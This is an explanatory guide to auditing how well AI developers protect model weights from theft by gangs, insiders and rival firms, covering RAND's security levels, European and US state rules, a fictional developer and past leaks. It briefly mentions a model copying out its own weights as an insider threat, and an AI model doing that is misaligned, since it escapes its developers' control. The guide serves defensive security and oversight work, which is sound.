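# Auditing Model Weight Security: How Outside Assessors Judge Whether Non-State Attackers Could Steal an AI Model

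## Model weights, theft and outside audits

AI models like those behind chatbots consist mainly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's output fits the developer's training data. Anyone with the finished weights and suitable hardware can run the model, so a company that sells access to a model without publishing it has to keep control of the weights. Security specialists use the term "exfiltration" for moving the weights, or enough information to rebuild them, outside the developer's control.

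A weight security audit is an outside examination of how well a company protects its model weights from theft. When the concern is non-state attackers, the auditor tries to establish whether a criminal group, lone hacker, insider, rival firm or activist could obtain a usable copy without a government's resources or direction. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND that sorts attackers into five classes and defences into five levels.

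### What a thief gains

RAND (2024) defines weights as all the parameters a model learns in training. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group on data-centre protection, described them in the talk *Security* as massive matrices, or tables of numbers. Weights are stored in data centres and sometimes also on researchers' laptops.

Model weights are worth stealing because they hold the results of the developer's investment. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture, which is the plan for how the weights fit together, and computing power to run the model. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. In 2024, the computing power cost an estimated half a US cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

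Once the weights are stolen, the developer's restrictions offer little protection. Filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so a stolen copy runs without them. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is trained into the weights, but Thiergart pointed out that whoever holds the weights can remove it. The developer also can't recall a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably two.

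Frontier models, the most capable of their day, take up terabytes of storage, according to RAND, which relied on an outside estimate for GPT-4. If a developer stores each parameter in two bytes, a common choice, a model with 500 billion parameters fills one terabyte (a trillion bytes). A transfer of that size is easier to notice or block than the theft of a document. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with research know-how, which can leave a company in a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. Weights are files that a company can gather in a few places and watch.

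Most people who work with a model need its answers and have no reason to read its weights freely, so a company can put restrictive software between its staff and the weights. However, the company cannot lock the weights away, because customers expect the model to be online at all times and its servers need the files to run it.

### Theft, leaks, imitation and open release

Fennmark is a fictional developer with one frontier model, whose weights take up 1 terabyte. It runs the model on its own cluster, a large group of linked servers, and rents more capacity from one cloud partner, which therefore also holds a copy of the weights. Customers send questions and receive answers through an application programming interface (API), which connects their software to Fennmark's, and never handle the weights.

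A weight security audit deals mainly with thefts and leaks. In a theft, someone copies Fennmark's weights without permission. The thief may be a gang that has broken into the cluster or a disgruntled Fennmark engineer with a valid login. A leak starts from a copy that Fennmark handed over willingly, as when its cloud partner holds the weights legitimately and one of the partner's technicians passes them to an outsider. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing about know-how, count a transfer as unauthorised if the recipient has no right to the material, whatever access the sender had. The same rule works for weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence institute RUSI, treats outside parties' access as a source of risk in itself, and includes theft of intellectual property among the dangers.

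A rival firm can also imitate the model without obtaining its weights. It buys ordinary access, collects many of the model's answers and trains its own model on them, a technique called distillation. Model extraction is a more ambitious technique in which the attacker tries to calculate the weights themselves from the answers.

Imitation needs other defences because the attacker learns from answers that Fennmark sends out through its normal service. Encrypting the stored files or cutting the number of staff with access does not stop a paying customer who asks a million questions. A limit on questions per account may help, as may software that spots suspicious patterns of use. RAND lists query limits separately from the protection of stored weights. The experts RAND consulted estimated that, against a company with only basic defences, a single attempt by the most capable criminals or insiders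 had at most a 20 per cent chance of success at extraction and a 20 to 40 per cent chance at distillation. RAND marked both techniques as liable to change very rapidly.

Some developers publish their models' weights. RAND excludes these models because protecting one copy is pointless when anyone can download another. On this point, an auditor only needs to confirm that Fennmark has not published this model's weights.

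Unauthorised use of a hosted model is a separate problem from weight theft, because querying a model does not give someone its weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter post, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 through access the company had given a contractor. An auditor would still want to know what else could be reached through the same access.

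### RAND's ladder of attackers and defences

A security claim means little unless it specifies the attacker, because a company that is safe from a hobbyist may still be defenceless against an intelligence service. RAND defined five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and paired each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. Each safeguard in the table is one example from a much longer list.

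| Class | Effort behind one operation | Example of an attacker | Level | Example of a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist who tries many targets at random | SL1 | A second proof of identity at login |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A freelance hacker looking for easy targets | SL2 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
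| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer means but real access | A criminal hacking group; a disgruntled researcher | SL3 | Staff reach the weights only through software that hinders copying |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | A foreign intelligence agency on a standard operation | SL4 | Hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave |
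| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | SL5 | Storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND classifies attackers by each class's definition and uses the class names only as illustrations. The attacker's budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3. OC3 is also the most mixed class. RAND grouped outside gangs and insiders together because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, although the necessary measures overlap only partly. An insider has far less money and skill than a ten-person team but starts with access that the team has to gain. Testing SL3 therefore requires auditors to examine both outside attacks and insider threats closely.

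Most non-state attackers fall within OC1 to OC3. RAND's examples for OC3 include world-renowned criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations and industrial spies. RAND assumes that OC4 attackers have advantages that private groups rarely have, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications networks. However, a large rival firm might spend $5 million on one operation and still have no legal cover, which would put it between OC3 and OC4. RAND advises readers to choose the class that fits best and adapt their defences where the attacker they fear differs from it.

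SL3 is the usual standard for judging a claim about non-state attackers because RAND defines it as protection that "can likely thwart" criminal syndicates or insiders. It includes all the measures of SL1 and SL2. SL2 does not cover insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

RAND put no figure on "likely", but its method suggests how much risk the word allows. RAND asked experts to score 38 methods of attack by the chance that one operation from a given class would succeed, usually against an average technology company with basic defences. The lowest score, 1, covers any chance up to 20 per cent. RAND then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1, and revised the lists in further rounds of consultation. A method that scores 1 for OC3 may therefore have no countermeasure of its own at SL3. RAND's table shows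 nine such methods, including armed break-in, although the accompanying text gives eight in one place and about a dozen in another. An auditor should not treat these methods as impossible, particularly where many attackers may try them.

The experts also disagreed about SL3, with some wanting it slightly stricter, some slightly looser, and others wanting to add or drop a few measures. RAND describes its lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They help an auditor notice when a company falls short in many areas, but a single missing measure is harder to interpret because the company may have achieved the same protection another way.

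Researchers were still using RAND's security levels in 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) builds on the highest level, SL5, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a possible SL5 building in which some links carry data in only one direction. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the attacker definitions and added a parallel set of levels for know-how, so a company that claims "level 3" now has to say what it is protecting.

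The expert scores need more caution than the definitions, because RAND warned that the scores described feasibility at the time and might change substantially. AI tools are one reason they might change. Thiergart mentioned in May 2025 that someone had just used o3, an OpenAI model, to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system. If such tools let two people do the work of ten, a group with an OC2 budget may perform like one in OC3, so an auditor needs current evidence of how much the tools help attackers.

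Outsiders can mostly only estimate companies' security levels. In May 2025, Thiergart thought most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3, with some still much lower. She added that nobody states this publicly. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at roughly SL3 a year or so later. A customer or regulator could not use either estimate to check whether a particular company's claim is true.

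### Audits and other outside assessments

An auditor takes a stated claim, gathers evidence for and against it under agreed terms of access, and gives a reasoned verdict. For example, Fennmark might claim that its weights have SL3 protection on its own cluster and at the cloud partner. The auditor would then have to examine the arrangements and staff at both places.

A certifier has a narrower job. It checks a company against a fixed list of requirements and issues a certificate if the company meets them. One of the about forty measures that RAND adds at SL3 is to implement NIST SP 800-171, a US government standard for protecting sensitive information on contractors' systems, or an equivalent. A certificate is good evidence that the company met the listed requirements on the systems it covers, but those systems may not include the servers that hold the weights. In a separate study of compliance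 regimes in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, RAND named four foundations: capable institutions, security requirements, verification and enforcement. An auditor can do the verification, but somebody else has to set the requirements and act on the results.

Penetration testers try to break into agreed systems within a set time and report the weaknesses they find. Breaking in proves that a way in exists, but a failed attempt is much harder to interpret, because the testers may have run out of time or the contract may have excluded the cloud partner. RAND lists outside reviews, penetration tests and red-team exercises (authorised attacks that show whether the defences stop or detect an intruder) as distinct measures. An auditor can use all of them as evidence, alongside documents, interviews and inspection of the controls.

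Evaluators test a model's behaviour by giving it questions and tasks to learn what it can and will do, such as whether it helps with a cyberattack. The results help show how much harm a stolen copy could cause, and therefore how much protection the weights need, but they show almost nothing about where the weights are stored or who can copy them.

Some proposals use "audit" to cover both safety and security, which can obscure this difference. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for the depth of an audit. An AAL-1 audit typically lasts a few weeks and relies on API access to several versions of a model and limited non-public information. API access helps an auditor study behaviour, but an auditor could question Fennmark's model for a month without learning how many copies of the weights exist. An AAL-2 audit takes months or longer and includes extensive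 internal documents, interviews with staff in several departments and some continuous monitoring. This is closer to what an auditor needs to judge whether the weights could be stolen.

Suppose Fennmark produces a certificate for its office network, a clean penetration test of its API and a favourable report on the model's behaviour. All three may be accurate, but the cloud partner still holds a terabyte of weights that none of the assessors has looked at, and a technician there may be able to copy them.

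## What laws and company commitments require

Suppose Fennmark's website promises "industry-leading security" for its model weights. An auditor cannot test that promise, because no finding would clearly show that Fennmark had broken it. If the auditor found that a technician at the cloud partner could copy the weights, Fennmark could reply that the promise covered only its own cluster, or that its competitors have the same weakness.

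A testable claim rules out such replies in advance by specifying which weights and attackers it covers, how long it holds, and how likely a theft may be before the claim counts as false. Laws and companies' own policies supply some of these details. The auditor should look there first, because Fennmark could pass an audit of a claim narrower than its legal duties and still break the law.

Most government rules for frontier developers cover weight security. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, found that nearly all the frameworks it examined require security measures such as protecting weights from unauthorised access. The rules differ much more on whether anyone outside the company has to check these measures.

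| Rules | What the company must do about weights | Outside audit | Does it reach weight security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Name the attackers it defends against and protect the weights from them | Outside security reviews, if the company's own expertise is inadequate | Yes, directly, when a review takes place |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework that covers its security practices for "unreleased" weights | Not required | No audit to reach it |
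| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | Not required | No audit to reach it |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish such a framework and comply with it | Every year from 2028 | Yes, as far as the framework makes specific promises |

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity from companies whose general-purpose AI (GPAI) models carry "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives the details. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, but adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the code's own objectives as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. According to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission can enforce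 the Act's rules for these models from 2 August 2026, and older models have until August 2027 to comply.

The code's sixth commitment covers weight theft. Each company must first set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences should stop, including "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". In setting this goal, the company must consider what its models can do now and what it expects them to do later.

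The code's wording specifies what kinds of attacker an auditor should consider, but not how capable they are. A non-state external threat could be a lone hobbyist or a professional gang. If Fennmark's Security Goal merely repeats that wording, the auditor should ask the company to pick an attacker class from RAND's scale. The code gives some support for that request, because it requires signatories to report how far their defences align with relevant standards or guidance, and cites RAND's report as an example.

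The code is clearer about which weights it covers and for how long. A company must protect a model's weights throughout the model's life, until it publishes or securely deletes them. If Fennmark withdrew an older model from sale two years ago but kept a backup, it must still protect that backup.

The duty's only exemption is for a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Fennmark's old model could become exempt if another company published the weights of a better one. An auditor should ask how Fennmark compared the models, because a model that is worse at programming than a freely available rival may still give better help with chemistry.

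The code requires companies to keep the risks that could arise from theft "acceptable", but it lets them write the criteria for that themselves and sets no maximum chance of theft. They must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but may express the result as a range of percentages or as a word such as "moderate", so two companies could both report a moderate risk and mean very different things. They must also leave a safety margin that allows for the possibility that someone gets round the defences or switches them off.

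Fennmark could also call its risk acceptable because it believes the model is fairly harmless, even if a thief could easily copy the weights. That conclusion would not show how likely theft is, so an auditor of weight security should ask for separate judgements of the chance of theft and the harm it could cause.

The Security Goal has a list of specific measures under it, each pairing an objective with a method. For example, a company must be able to account for every stored copy of the weights, and the listed method is a secure internal register of devices and locations. A company may use another method if it achieves the same objective and the company justifies the choice to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models. An auditor who checks only for the listed methods could fail a sound system that uses a different one, or pass a register that nobody has updated for a year.

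Some measures are precise enough to test as they stand. Companies must check at least every six months which people and software are allowed to access the weights, and their encryption must offer at least 256-bit security. Other measures, such as special hardware that shields the weights while the model is running, apply only "as appropriate". Companies may also phase measures in as a model becomes more capable. In both cases, the auditor first has to find out what Fennmark decided was appropriate, when it decided this and why.

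The measures on insiders leave a gap for Fennmark because they do not mention cloud providers' staff by name. They call for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights. A technician at the cloud partner works for a different company but may have as much access as any contractor. The code also treats a model that copies out its own weights as an insider threat, so an audit that covers only human thieves should state that limit.

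The code calls for outside reviews only under certain conditions. Its objective is independent validation of the defences "if internal expertise is inadequate", and its method is regular external reviews "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks". Fennmark could argue that it needs no outside review because its own engineers are good enough, even though those engineers, however skilled, are not independent of the company.

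The code is stricter about outside tests of a model's behaviour than about outside security reviews. Companies must bring in qualified outside evaluators to test behaviour unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed, or they have searched and found nobody suitable. If they don't use outside evaluators, they must explain why in their Model Report to the AI Office. They must also attach any available reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows, but that provision doesn't require them to explain why there are none. The AI Office could therefore receive a Model Report with several outside evaluations of the model's behaviour and no outside assessment of its weight security.

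### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires less. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists ten topics the framework must address, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by people inside or outside the company.

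As amended, New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same wording, including the same phrase about unreleased weights (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The governor signed the Act in December 2025 and the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley.

"Unreleased" could mean that Fennmark has not published the weights, or only that it has not yet put the model on sale. Fennmark sells its model's answers but has never published the weights, so under the second reading the protection would end on launch day. The first reading makes more sense, since a thief gains just as much from a model that is already on sale. It also fits the Illinois law, which uses the same word but has a separate term, "deploy", for making a model available to others. An auditor can avoid the question by writing a claim that covers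 the weights before and after launch.

The phrase about inside and outside parties is broad enough to cover Fennmark's cloud technician, whether a lawyer would class the technician as an insider or an outsider. But it does not indicate how capable a thief the company must withstand, or how often a thief may succeed.

Neither state requires an outside audit, though developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. Earlier drafts of New York's law included third-party audits, but the final law omits them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

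Not everyone agrees that publication is enough. ARI, an American advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify that companies comply. ARI also wanted federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce standards, including minimum safety measures.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable. It presents the law as a way to avoid the risks of both acting too early, which may lock in bad rules, and waiting, which may leave the public exposed. California trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies have powers to verify their claims. Singer and colleagues accept that the state still needs to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment.

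For now, ARI has the stronger case on weight security. An official can read in Fennmark's framework that the company restricts access to its weights, but cannot tell from it whether a technician at the cloud partner can copy them. The state's power to verify would help only if somebody used it to examine the servers.

### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it a significant step beyond the laws in California and New York because developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* also finds no equivalent requirement in either state.

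The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires audits to begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A company counts if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor and the developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result.

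The audit covers weight security indirectly. Each large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including the security of unreleased weights, which is worded as in California's law. The auditor checks compliance with the whole section of the law that contains these requirements.

How much an audit achieves depends on how specific the company's written commitments are. If Fennmark's framework promises that only twelve named engineers can read the weights, the auditor has to find out whether anyone else can. A promise of "robust protections" gives the auditor very little to check.

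The law does not name a class of attacker or an acceptable chance of theft. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls in detail. A favourable report may therefore mean only that Fennmark faithfully carried out a weak plan. A good auditor can point out the weakness when assessing internal controls, but the law does not require the auditor to judge whether the plan would prevent theft.

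Another weakness is that the law's rules on auditors' qualifications do not mention computer security. The auditing firm must be competent and have experience of working with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. A firm could meet that requirement with specialists in model behaviour and send nobody who has inspected a data centre. The audit report must list the people involved and describe their methods, so readers who want to rely on it for weight security should start with those details.

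A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The law's more important effect may be to make previously voluntary promises legally binding. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, so that it contains fewer commitments the company could break.

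The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company implements its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Vague wording weakens this ban too, because a claim that security is "industry-leading" is hard to prove false.

Auditors should not read much into a lack of incident reports. In Illinois, theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" in its own right only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a gang copied Fennmark's weights, the company might have nothing to report until someone was hurt. California Assembly staff describe a definition that begins the same way in their analysis of SB 53. By contrast, signatories of the European code must normally report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. The auditor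 should therefore ask for Fennmark's internal security incident records and not rely on what the company has told the authorities.

### Promises in company policies

Developers also publish their own safety policies, and under the Illinois law these can become the standard for the audit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of several developers. The companies set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and have to tighten their security as a model approaches one. Every policy in METR's original comparison included a commitment to secure the weights against increasingly sophisticated adversaries.

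With this design, the attackers a company promises to stop depend on the model. Fennmark might promise protection from criminal groups only for models that score above a threshold on a biology test. If its latest model scores just below the threshold, the promise does not apply, even if a rival firm badly wants the weights. The auditor therefore needs to know which tier Fennmark assigned to the model and what evidence it used.

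Companies often refer to these tiers by short labels. Anthropic, for example, deployed Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). A customer who knows the label still needs to know which attackers the tier covers. Companies revise their policies, so the attackers covered can change while the label stays the same. An auditor should therefore attach the exact, dated version of the policy to the claim. The Illinois law makes this easier by requiring large developers to publish any material change to their framework within 30 days and to justify it.

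Exclusions deserve as much attention as promises, especially when they concern insiders. Suppose Fennmark promises to stop "insiders" but excludes those with "privileged access" in a footnote. The promise would then not cover the administrators of its cluster, who are among the people best placed to copy the weights. Fennmark may have a sensible reason for the exclusion, since defending a system against the people who run it is expensive. But a customer who read only the main text would think the promise covered administrators.

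The cloud partner's staff are harder to classify. Fennmark might regard them as outsiders because it does not employ them, while the partner regards them as insiders because they have valid logins. If the partner also develops AI models, its technicians work for a rival firm and have an insider's access. A policy that promises protection from "corporate espionage" but excludes some insiders could be read as either covering or excluding theft by such a technician. The auditor should get Fennmark to choose one reading in writing before the fieldwork starts, because afterwards the company will know which one suits it.

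A company can promise to take specific security measures or to achieve a result. An auditor can check fairly directly whether a company keeps a promise about a measure, such as "All staff use a second proof of identity at login." A promise about a result, such as "Criminal groups cannot steal our weights," could be false even if every listed measure works. The Illinois audit mostly concerns measures, because the auditor checks whether the company did what it had written down. The European code requires companies to explain how their measures meet the Security Goal. A weight security audit needs a claim about the result, and the measures are part of the evidence for that claim.

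### A testable claim for Fennmark

Fennmark can now replace "industry-leading security" with a claim an auditor can test. The easiest part is specifying which weights the claim covers. A claim about "the model" could leave out backups, copies saved during training and versions adapted for particular customers, any of which might be nearly as useful to a thief. The claim should cover the weights of every model Fennmark has not published, wherever they are, including at the cloud partner. It must also define theft as taking any usable copy, because a thief who gets a compressed copy that works almost as well as the original has succeeded.

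Fennmark can define the attacker using RAND's class OC3, which covers both criminal groups and insiders. The claim should also define "insider" to include anyone who works for Fennmark, its contractors or the cloud partner, whatever their level of access. Fennmark may decide that it can defend against one dishonest employee but not two working together, which is a legitimate limit if Fennmark states it in the claim.

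The likelihood of theft per attempt is very different from the likelihood per year. Suppose ten groups each try once in a year, each has a 20 per cent chance of success (the upper end of RAND's lowest score), and the outcomes are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. To keep the chance for the year below 5 per cent, Fennmark would have to hold each group's chance to about 0.5 per cent.

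Real attempts are rarely independent. If all ten groups depend on the same software flaw, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance that at least one succeeds will be closer to the chance for a single attempt. The claim should therefore give a figure for the whole year and state how many serious attempts it assumes. An auditor cannot measure a 5 per cent chance by staging a few attacks, but the figure is still useful because it records how much risk Fennmark accepts, and so how strong the evidence needs to be.

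The claim also needs a start date, an end date and conditions that would end it early, which could be modeled on the European code. Signatories to the code must state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, and they must normally update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. Fennmark's conditions might include a move to a second cloud provider, a major change to the software that runs the model, or good evidence that new AI tools have made small criminal groups much more capable.

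Put together, the claim could read:

> During 2028, there is less than a 5 per cent chance that attackers within RAND's class OC3 will obtain a usable copy of the weights of any model that Fennmark has not published. The claim covers every copy held by Fennmark or its cloud partner and assumes at most ten serious attempts. Attackers include any one person working for Fennmark, its contractors or the cloud partner. It does not cover operations by states, insiders working together, models that copy out their own weights, or attempts to imitate or reconstruct a model from its answers.

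A customer may find 5 per cent too high or object to one of the exclusions. Both are now visible, so the customer can negotiate over them or buy elsewhere.

Before the work begins, Fennmark and the auditor should also agree on which findings would disprove the claim. These might include a copy of the weights on a machine that Fennmark did not know about and does not protect, or a technician at the cloud partner who, acting alone, can copy the weights without setting off an alarm. If the auditor then finds such a technician, the agreement prevents Fennmark from replying that its claim covered only its own cluster.

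## Who the non-state attackers are and what they have achieved

Fennmark's claim covers everyone in RAND's class OC3, from a ten-person gang to a single technician at the cloud partner. These attackers want different things from the weights and start with different access, so a defence that stops one may do nothing against another. The auditor therefore writes a short profile of each kind of attacker and uses it to decide which attack routes to examine.

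### Writing an attacker profile

A profile records the attacker's goal, starting access, money, time, skill and willingness to risk being caught. The table gives four profiles for Fennmark. The entries are working assumptions, and Fennmark and the auditor should argue over them before fieldwork starts.

| | Extortion group | Bribed or disgruntled employee | Rival firm | Small team using AI tools |
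|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A ransom | A bribe, revenge or a new career | A better model for less money | Money or a reputation |
| Starting access | None, or a login bought from another criminal | A valid login | A customer account, perhaps a recruit inside | None |
| Money | Up to $1 million | Very little | $1 million or more | Up to $10,000 |
| Time | Weeks or months | A year or more, alongside the job | Months | Days |
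| Skill | Good at break-ins, knows little about AI | Knows the systems, may know little about hacking | Strong in AI, hires its hackers | One to three capable people, with AI doing much of the work |
| Tolerance of being caught | High once it has the files | Low | Very low | High |

What an attacker has to achieve depends on its goal. An extortion group must copy the weights and threaten to publish them, but it doesn't need expensive hardware because it never has to run the model. A rival firm has to run the model and hide its origin for as long as it uses it. The rival can also get part of what it wants, at less legal risk, by imitating the model through a customer account, so the auditor should ask what the rival would gain from the weights that it couldn't get by imitation.

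"Being caught" can mean that defenders notice a theft while it is happening or that the police identify the thief afterwards. An extortion group only has to stay hidden until the copy is complete, because it then announces the theft itself. An employee also has to fear being identified later, because the employer knows who they are. Records that link every use of the weights to a named person may therefore deter Fennmark's engineers, but they won't deter a gang in a country that does not extradite its citizens.

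Extortion groups also announce thefts that may never have happened. In December 2026 a group called Inc Ransom claimed to hold 650 gigabytes of Nvidia's data, two weeks after another group, The Gentlemen, made a similar claim. Nvidia had found no sign of a break-in when it responded to The Gentlemen's claim, and researchers suspected that Inc Ransom had repackaged The Gentlemen's files, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly hit by another data breach* (2026). An auditor should not count such an announcement as a theft. But if a gang claimed to have Fennmark's weights, the company would need records good enough to show whether the claim was true.

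Attackers can also work together. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that Google's security researchers found some groups breaking into companies' cloud accounts and others reselling the stolen access. A gang might bribe a technician at Fennmark's cloud partner. Fennmark's claim excludes insiders who work together, but it still applies to an outside gang that has bribed one insider. The auditor should write a separate profile for that pair, because it combines the gang's skill with the technician's access and is probably the most dangerous attacker the claim covers.

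### What attackers have taken so far

| Victim | Way in | What the attackers got | Model weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft, 2022 | Mostly stolen or purchased logins | Source code, staff credentials, company data | None reported |
| Google, 2022–23 | An engineer's own login | Documents on chips and data-centre software | None reported |
| Meta, 2023 | Approved researchers already had the files | The Llama models | Yes, through a leak |
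| Mistral, 2024 | A customer already had a copy | A compressed version of an older model | Yes, through a leak |
| Mercor, 2026 | A compromised software component | Possibly AI companies' training data | None reported |
| OpenAI, July 2026 (authorised test) | Software behind a public forum | Employees' accounts and access to private code | None reported |
| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Internal credentials, then a cloud provider | Secrets, billing details, datasets, "incomplete models" | Possibly |

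Both clear losses of weights happened without a break-in, after the developer gave copies to outsiders and relied on them to protect the files. In early 2023 Meta gave its first Llama models to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted the files on a public message board. In January 2024 a compressed copy of an older model by the French developer Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Fennmark likewise relies on its cloud partner's staff to protect a copy of its weights.

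The International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by about thirty governments, found no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is weak support for Fennmark's claim that the chance of theft in a year is below 5 per cent. Suppose ten developers had each held valuable weights for three years, or 30 company-years in total, and that every theft would have come to light. If the true risk were 5 per cent a year for each company, the chance of seeing no theft would be 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, it would still be about 4 per cent. A clean record of that length could therefore easily occur by luck even if the risk were slightly above Fennmark's limit. Thefts may also go unnoticed or unreported, which weakens the evidence further.

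Criminals may also have had easier ways to make money from AI. In a scheme that security firms call LLMjacking, attackers steal the digital keys that let a company's software use an AI model and sell access to the model while the victim pays the bill. One resale service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month. Help Net Security reports that an attacker who supplied the service made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million.

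These thefts are fast and don't require a large transfer of data. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the security firm Wiz traced two stolen keys and found that the thieves tested both within 30 minutes. One key was later used for about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. Wiz counted at least 14 AI hosting platforms that reported security incidents between October and early November 2026, but it could not attribute all the incidents to one group.

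A gang that can earn money this way has little reason to move a terabyte of weights and then pay for hardware to run them. The lack of confirmed weight thefts may therefore partly reflect criminals' priorities, which could change. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims noticed their keys had been stolen and cancelled them. Victims could not cancel a stolen copy of the weights, so a reseller with enough hardware might come to prefer one.

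### Gangs and insiders at large technology firms

Lapsus$, a loose group that included several teenagers, broke into some of the world's largest technology firms in 2021 and 2022. *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups*, by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board (2023), found that the attackers relied mainly on cheap, well-known methods, such as buying stolen logins, taking over phone numbers and bribing employees. Attackers in these circles paid as much as $20,000 a week for access to a phone company's systems.

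Lapsus$ stole valuable material. Nvidia confirmed the theft of staff credentials and proprietary information, Samsung confirmed the theft of source code for its Galaxy devices, and Microsoft confirmed the theft of some source code through a single compromised account. Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about a terabyte from Nvidia, as much data as Fennmark's weights. Nvidia did not confirm that figure, but an auditor should not assume that size alone protects a file from a teenage group like Lapsus$.

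Some members were extremely willing to risk being caught. One broke into the games company Rockstar while on bail for earlier attacks. A profile that assumes attackers will avoid any serious risk of arrest would not have covered him. The board also found that companies fared better if they used login checks stronger than texted codes and responded quickly to suspicious account activity. An auditor can start by checking for these defenses, since an OC3 attacker may well try simple methods first.

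The best-documented insider case at an AI developer involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice, he copied thousands of pages of confidential material to a personal account over about a year while secretly building ties with technology companies in China. The material described Google's AI chips and the systems and software that make thousands of chips work together. Prosecutors did not allege that he took model weights.

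Ding fits the employee profile because he already had access and patiently copied the material in small amounts that looked like normal work. He also fits part of the rival profile, because he founded his own AI company while Google still employed him. But his case is only a partial guide to weight theft, because documents are small, while Fennmark's weights fill a terabyte and most of its staff have no reason to read them. An engineer who copied the weights as slowly as Ding copied documents would need far longer than a year, unless they found a faster, unmonitored route.

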